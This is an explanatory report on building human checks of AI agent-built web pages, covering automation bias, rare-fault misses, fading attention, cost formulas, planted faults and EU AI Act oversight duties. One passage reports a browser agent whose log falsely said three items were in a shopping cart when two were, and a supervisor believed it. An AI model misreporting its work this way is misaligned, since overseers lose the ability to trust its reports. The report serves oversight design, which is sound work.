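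When participants got feedback, the human and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.12. Without feedback, they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. The contrast was stronger when the AI explained its answers, where the pair did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. None of the studies gave feedback to only some participants, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern.

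### Why people trust a machine's verdict too much

Automation bias can lower a checker's recall in two ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that an automated system doesn't flag, and they follow its wrong advice.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested the first of these on a task much like checking pages. In the experiment, 42 students looked for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked. One group worked alone, while the other received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects.

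The robot marked defects perfectly in the first three-quarters of the pictures but missed five in the last quarter. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who worked after the robot. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. The second group seems to have looked in the right places but paid less attention.

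In the worked example, a similar drop in recall, from the first group's 84% to the second group's 66%, would mean that the person finds about 40 of the 60 faults the critic misses, instead of about 50. The actual drop might be smaller, because the critic finds only 40% of the faults, while the robot found almost 95% of the defects overall. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people who checked a document second missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when it was less reliable.

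The second form, accepting wrong advice, has the most evidence from untrained people. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online checked figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each figure was presented as the value "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and inserted the errors themselves.

People caught 82% of the errors with changed digits and about 77% of those with values from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors when spotting them required understanding the reporting rules, which were printed on the screen. And 79% of people rejected a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies count emissions from electricity.

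Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections than the others. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

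*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They moved to the AI's side of an important threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. They were right to move in 29 of these and wrong in 38, and those 38 are about 7% of all assessments. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right.

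*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on work like their own. This is a reason to worry about paying strangers to approve pages, though the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work.

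Agents add another difficulty because their accounts of what they did can be plausible but wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to add a pizza to a shopping cart. A participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, read in the agent's log that all three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

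That was the only failure in nine attempts at the task. But 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer, even though people were supervising. When participants in a later study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

Whether people catch a fault can depend more on how visible it is than on how hard they try. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that produced no warning, while remaining highly confident in their judgment. Some had run only general checks that could not have revealed the problem. Because these were programming tasks, the result is stronger evidence about hidden faults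 than about layout.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described it in 2005, and many laboratory experiments have since reproduced it. When targets appear in at most one picture in ten, untrained people may miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

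In the worked example, one page in ten is faulty, which matches the rate of one picture in ten. A person who finds 90% of faults in a test where half the pages are faulty might therefore find only 60% in the actual job.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session.

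The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. In Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of those items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees cut-off labels every day may likewise overlook the one page where a button covers the price.

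*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It measured sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. A simple miss rate mixes the two together.

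People's sensitivity hardly changed, but they became much more reluctant to report a target (g = 1.80). Smaller studies found larger shifts, so this figure is probably too high. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices.

A stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as recall. The usual model of such decisions assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the reviewer in the worked example could go from 90% recall and 5% false alarms to 70% recall and 0.8% false alarms with no change in their ability to tell faulty pages from sound ones. On 1,000 pages, they would miss 20 more faults, and false alarms would fall from 45 to about seven. The reviewer would look more careful to others, because nearly every report would be right.

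Other researchers emphasise lapses of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and recorded how often their minds wandered. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. Both explanations could be partly true, since someone who expects to find nothing has little reason to concentrate.

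The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven changes, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the normal work with short bursts in which targets were frequent and each answer got feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Feedback can also make the problem worse. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. When almost every picture is clean, they keep learning that there was nothing to find. This complicates the more hopeful result of Berger and colleagues, because people who learn from feedback when to distrust an AI may also learn from it to expect no faults.

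### How quickly does attention fade?

A checker's recall can also fall during a single session. Psychologists have studied this vigilance decrement since 1948, when Norman Mackworth found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The decline comes sooner in harder tasks.

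According to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), researchers agree that the decline in vigilance is real but disagree about its cause. The decline is also hard to measure. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a falling detection rate can mean that people notice less or that they have become more reluctant to report what they notice. Many standard tasks produce too few false alarms for researchers to tell which.

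Reviewing pages is easier in one respect than watching for a brief signal, because a cut-off label stays on the screen and a reviewer whose mind wanders can look again. But the job is much longer. At two minutes a page, 1,000 pages take 33 hours, and attention might begin to fade after 10 to 17 pages. Nobody seems to have measured how fast recall falls when people review an agent's pages.

### When is a check worth its cost?

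To decide whether a check pays, one also needs three costs:

- c is the cost of checking one page.
- m is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends looking into it.
- L is how much more a fault costs if it reaches users than if the checker finds it. The cost of the repair itself drops out, because someone has to make the repair either way.

Compared with no check at all, checking a set of pages pays if

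p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × m

The left side is the average saving per page, and the right side is the average cost per page. The check breaks even when

L = [c + (1 − p) × f × m] / (p × r)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person takes two minutes per page at $15 an hour, so c is $0.50, and that each false alarm costs $2. Checking all 1,000 pages saves money if an escaped fault costs more than $6.56. The pages that the critic flags are more likely to be faulty, so the threshold is $3.56 for them and $8.56 for the rest.

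These two points matter more than the average. If an escaped fault costs $7, checking every page would cost less than checking none, and checking only the flagged pages would cost the least.

The next table gives the total cost of each arrangement, including missed faults, false alarms and the person's time. It excludes the cost of running the critic, which is less than a cent per page.

| Who checks | Escaped fault costs $2 | $5 | $20 | $100 |
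|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 | $500 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Critic alone | $480 | $660 | $1,560 | $6,360 |
| Person only on flagged pages | $256 | $448 | $1,408 | $6,528 |
| Person on every page | $610 | $640 | $790 | $1,590 |
| Critic's flags stand, and the person checks the other pages | $834 | $852 | $942 | $1,422 |

The cheapest arrangement depends on the cost of a missed fault. At $2, it is best not to check. At $5, the person should check only the flagged pages, and at $20, every page. At $100, it is also worth keeping all of the critic's flags, because four fewer faults escape, which saves more than the extra false alarms cost. Keeping all the flags loses this advantage if the critic finds only faults that the person would have found anyway.

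If the person's recall falls to 70%, the break-even points rise to $4.57 for the flagged pages and $11 for the others. So the same person may be worth employing at the start of a session but not after several hours.

A better agent makes the check harder to justify. If only 1% of the pages are faulty, checking every page breaks even when each escaped fault costs about $67, up from $6.56. If the person's recall also falls to 60% because faults have become rare, the break-even point rises to about $100. The check might still make sense for a shop's payment page, where a hidden price could cost far more than that, but probably not for an internal newsletter.

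For faults the person can't see, such as subtle security holes, the catch rate r is zero, so the check prevents no harm, however serious an escaped fault would be.

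## How should a human check be built around these gaps?

The faults a person should look for depend on the agent and the work, so a team has to identify them before it designs the check. For decades, airports and breast-screening programmes have relied on people to find rare problems in images. Their checkers are trained, so their methods are a better guide to designing a check for non-experts than their scores are to how well non-experts will do.

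### From a list of faults to a division of labour

A human check should start with a list of the faults that would hurt the people who use the work. Without one, checkers report whatever they happen to notice, and nobody can count what they miss. The best sources for the list are user complaints and returned work. A team that has neither can borrow the 11 defect types in *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), which come from more than 200 real submissions to an AI website builder and related bug reports. A person can find eight of them by looking or clicking: covered elements, crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor contrast, overflow, wrong proportions and controls that don't respond. The other three are errors in the structure of the code. Teams tend to list faults that are easy to describe and forget the expensive ones, so it helps to write an estimated cost beside each type.

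The next step is to test people and the current agent on your own pages, because published scores come from other pages and often from older models. A reasonable test has 60 faulty pages and 60 clean ones. Some of the faulty pages can be past failures, and the team can plant faults in the rest. Lei and colleagues had a language model insert each defect into a clean page and kept the exact text replacement that undoes it, so they knew the right answer for each defect.

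Suppose people find 48 of the 60 faults and the agent finds 27. The 95% intervals are 68% to 88% for people and 33% to 58% for the agent, so people are clearly ahead. With 20 faulty pages and the same success rates, the intervals would overlap. Sixty faulty pages are still too few to compare eight types of fault, so the test should cover the most damaging types first. The results will be misleading if designers take the test but other people will do the checking. The test also overstates everyone's success rate, because half the pages are faulty and people miss more faults when faults are rare.

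The human check should then cover only the types of fault that people find better than the agent does. Letting the AI decide case by case, by passing on whatever it is unsure about, barely helped when Xu and colleagues tried it on 952 test items. The best routing method raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks its confidence gave no information about whether it was right. These were reasoning tasks and the model was small, but the same problem seems likely with pages, because a model that overlooks a cut-off label won't report being unsure about it.

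Software should handle the remaining checks. A program can compare an edited page with the old version, and a browser agent can click through the site. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) ran five browser tests after each change a coding agent made to a web application. Three covered the new feature, one checked that it worked with an older feature, and one repeated an earlier test. This mix is worth copying because the 14 models tested did worst when new features had to work with old ones. In an earlier validation of this testing method, the verdicts matched people's 86% to 94% of the time. A team may stop questioning passed tests, so someone should recheck a few passes at random.

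### What the checker should see

The checker should open the finished page in a browser at both phone and laptop widths. They should not see the agent's summary, because people may believe it over what the page shows.

For an edited page, the old and new versions should appear side by side, with a program marking the regions that differ.

"Does this page look right?" invites a glance and a yes. Specific questions, one at a time, make the checker look for something:

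- Can you read every label to the end?
- Does anything cover something else?
- Does any button or icon look different from the others of its kind?
- Does each picture match its description?
- Click the main button. Did it do what it promised?

The evidence for asking one question at a time is indirect. Radiologists have a related problem called "satisfaction of search": after finding one abnormality, a reader is more likely to miss another. Fixed questions can draw attention away from a fault that nobody thought to list, so the last question should be whether anything else looks wrong.

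Reporting a fault should take one click, since people in the emissions experiment let more errors through when each rejection meant extra work.

### Record the person's judgment before showing the AI's

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded their own assessments before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

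Whether that independence helps depends on whether the AI is right. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who recorded first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96%. The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for those who recorded first and 91% for the others. The groups were small, so differences of this size could be luck. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, so recording first took no extra time.

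Other experiments also support having people decide before they see the AI's answer, but not conclusively. According to the review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who decide first rely less on wrong advice, though one study found no difference in accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that deciding first doesn't necessarily help people tell when to trust the AI. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's on average, and further under time pressure.

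Asking people to record their judgment before they see the AI's is most justified for faults that people spot better than the AI does, and those are the only faults people should be given to check. But people rarely change a judgment once they have recorded it. Fogliato and colleagues' second group revised only 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI's.

In German breast screening, radiologists took a second look at some cases when an AI system disagreed with them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the system. The radiologist read each case first. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the case highly suspicious, the software marked the place and prompted another look. Radiologists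 accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. Those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

Radiologists may have taken these objections seriously because they were rare, appearing in fewer than one in 100 cases, and pointed to a specific spot. The same design would suit web pages. The person answers first, and the software then shows only the AI's strongest objections, each with a box around the suspected fault. If the person and the AI still disagree, someone else should decide.

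### Planted faults, breaks and rotation

Airports keep screeners alert by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. It makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures how many threats they find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their results fall below a minimum.

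The method fails if people learn to recognise the plants. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. High scores on plants can also overstate how well people detect threats. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, though that test may have differed from the plants in other ways too.

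The most realistic faults to plant in a web page are ones the agent has actually made, put back into a copy of a finished page. The copy must never reach users. The original still needs to be checked, because the planted fault may have distracted the checker from a real one. Airports rescreen bags with planted items for security reasons. Checkers should get feedback after planted faults but not after every clean page, so that they don't learn to expect no faults.

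The evidence on breaks is mixed. EU rules limit continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time during a four-month trial. The screeners' hit rate fell over a session only when they had many bags to get through, because they sped up. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of planted items at first, but 87% after half an hour.

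Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 specialists reading mammograms from 1.07 million women. Late in sessions of up to 200 women's images, the specialists found as many cancers as at the start and raised fewer false alarms. They set their own pace and chose their own breaks.

Pace therefore seems to matter more than how long people work. A team should avoid quotas and per-page time limits, and let people stop when they feel tired. Sessions of 20 to 30 minutes are a cautious starting point for untrained people, who may behave differently from specialists. Buser and colleagues' screeners averaged 35 minutes when they could choose how long to work. After a session, airport screeners take a break or rotate to another position. Both groups in the trial did this, so the trial doesn't show how much rotation helps.

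### A second checker, an expert and the power to stop

In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If even one of them finds it suspicious, both discuss it in a conference with a head radiologist. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, 54,337 cases went to conference, and the radiologists dismissed nearly two-thirds of them and called back 19,330 women for further tests.

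The second reader should not see the first one's answer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second found it in only 20 of 52 readings. Those cancers were presumably hard to see, but the missing marks may also have reassured the second reader. If the first answer can't be hidden, telling the second reader whether it came from a person or an AI helps. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't.

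An untrained checker can't resolve some doubts alone. For example, a checker who sees another customer's name on an order page can't tell whether it is test data or a leak. Checkers need a named expert to ask, or they will guess.

Checkers also need the power to hold a page without asking the person whose deadline depends on it. A manager who releases a held page should have to record why. If managers release pages often, either the checkers are raising too many false alarms or they don't have the power to stop a page in practice.

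### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some of this will become a legal duty in the EU for high-risk AI systems. Article 14, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, monitor, interpret and override them, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to halt a system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

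A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

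Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Students missed more circuit-board defects when a robot had inspected the boards first, even though they said they had tried hard. The article sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure it. Planting faults would show whether oversight works, and recording the person's judgment before they see the AI's would limit the bias. Overseers must also understand the system's limitations, so an untrained person who only looks at pages could not satisfy the article alone.

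### A worked case: 200 pages a week

Suppose a team ships 200 agent-built pages a week for online shops, a use that is unlikely to count as high-risk. From its own test, the team estimates that 10% of the pages have a visible fault, and that a checker finds 80% of the faults and flags 5% of the clean pages. A check takes four minutes at $15 an hour, or $1 per page. A false alarm costs $2, and a fault that reaches users costs $50. These numbers are invented, and a real team would use its own.

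One person checks every page. A second person independently checks the 20 pages where a fault would do the most harm, such as payment pages. The team also plants ten faults a week, about one for every 20 pages. The airport trial by Buser and colleagues used a rate of one image in 45, but at that rate a small team would wait months for a useful sample.

After the person has answered, an AI critic raises its objections. A critic with ProofJudge's error rates would add about 15 false alarms a week and point out about two faults the person missed, if the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

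| Weekly task | Time |
|---|---|
| One check of all 200 pages | 13 h 20 min |
| Second check of 20 pages | 1 h 20 min |
| Ten planted faults | 40 min |
| About 17 objections from the critic | 20 min |
| Total for checkers | 15 h 40 min |

Four part-time checkers could do this in about two six-page sessions each per day. A developer would need another two or three hours to settle the 30 or so flagged pages. The checkers cost about $235 a week. The first check alone should catch 16 of the 20 faulty pages, saving $800.

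The team writes down its stopping rules before it starts:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A payment page hides a price or blocks a purchase | The checker holds that page at once |
| Checkers find eight or more faulty pages among the day's 40 | The team holds all 40 and looks for a common cause |
| Checkers find 26 or fewer of 40 planted faults in four weeks | The team shortens sessions or changes the questions |
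| Checkers find ten or fewer faulty pages in four weeks, but at least 27 of the 40 planted faults | The team checks a random 40 pages a week instead of all 200 |
| Checkers find two or more faulty pages in a weekly sample of 40 | The team goes back to checking every page |

On a normal day, checkers find about three faulty pages. They would find eight or more by chance on 1.3% of days, or about once every 16 weeks. If the fault rate tripled to 30%, they would find that many on 78% of days.

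The limit for planted faults works in a similar way. Checkers whose true detection rate is still 80% would find 26 or fewer about 2% of the time, while checkers whose rate has dropped to 60% would do so nearly 80% of the time. The limit applies to the team rather than to individuals, because each checker sees only about ten planted faults in four weeks, and finding eight of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

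The rule for cutting back is based on the costs. Each page costs $1 to check plus about $0.10 in false alarms, and each fault found saves $50. The check pays for itself if it finds at least one real fault in about 45 pages, or about 18 in four weeks. A check that just breaks even would find ten or fewer in four weeks only about 4% of the time. The planted faults are essential for telling whether a low count means there are few real faults or the checkers are inattentive. Payment pages keep their full check because a fault there costs far more than $50.

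With random samples of 40 pages, the team might not notice right away if the agent got worse. Checkers would find two or more faulty pages in 84% of weekly samples if the fault rate returned to 10%, compared with 4% if it stayed at 1%.

### How to notice that a gap has closed

A gap can close because the agent leaves fewer faults, which the team will see in its weekly counts. It can also close because an AI critic becomes as good as people at finding faults. To detect that, the team should rerun its 120-page test, with the AI critic as the checker, whenever the model or the harness changes.

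The team should write down the threshold for handing a type of fault to the critic before the results arrive, or people with a deadline will argue for a convenient one. For example, the critic could take over a type once it finds at least as many of those faults as people do and flags no more clean pages than they do. The checkers can then move to a type that the critic still misses. The team should keep the test pages private so that they don't end up in training data. It should also replace some of them for each new test with pages that contain recent faults, because the old ones reflect the weaknesses of an older model.

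The German study is an example of evidence for such a handover. The AI labelled 154,891 mammograms in its group as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They sent 8,032 to conference and called back 1,905 women, but found only 20 cancers, about 1% of the group's total. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those images, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of the group without AI. However, radiologists could see the "normal" label and spent less time on those images, so they may have missed some cancers because of it. A team testing a handover this way should hide the AI's label until the person has answered.

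A gap can also reopen if the team switches to a cheaper model, so the team should repeat the test before that model's first page ships. It should then go back to checking every page until four weeks of results justify a smaller sample.
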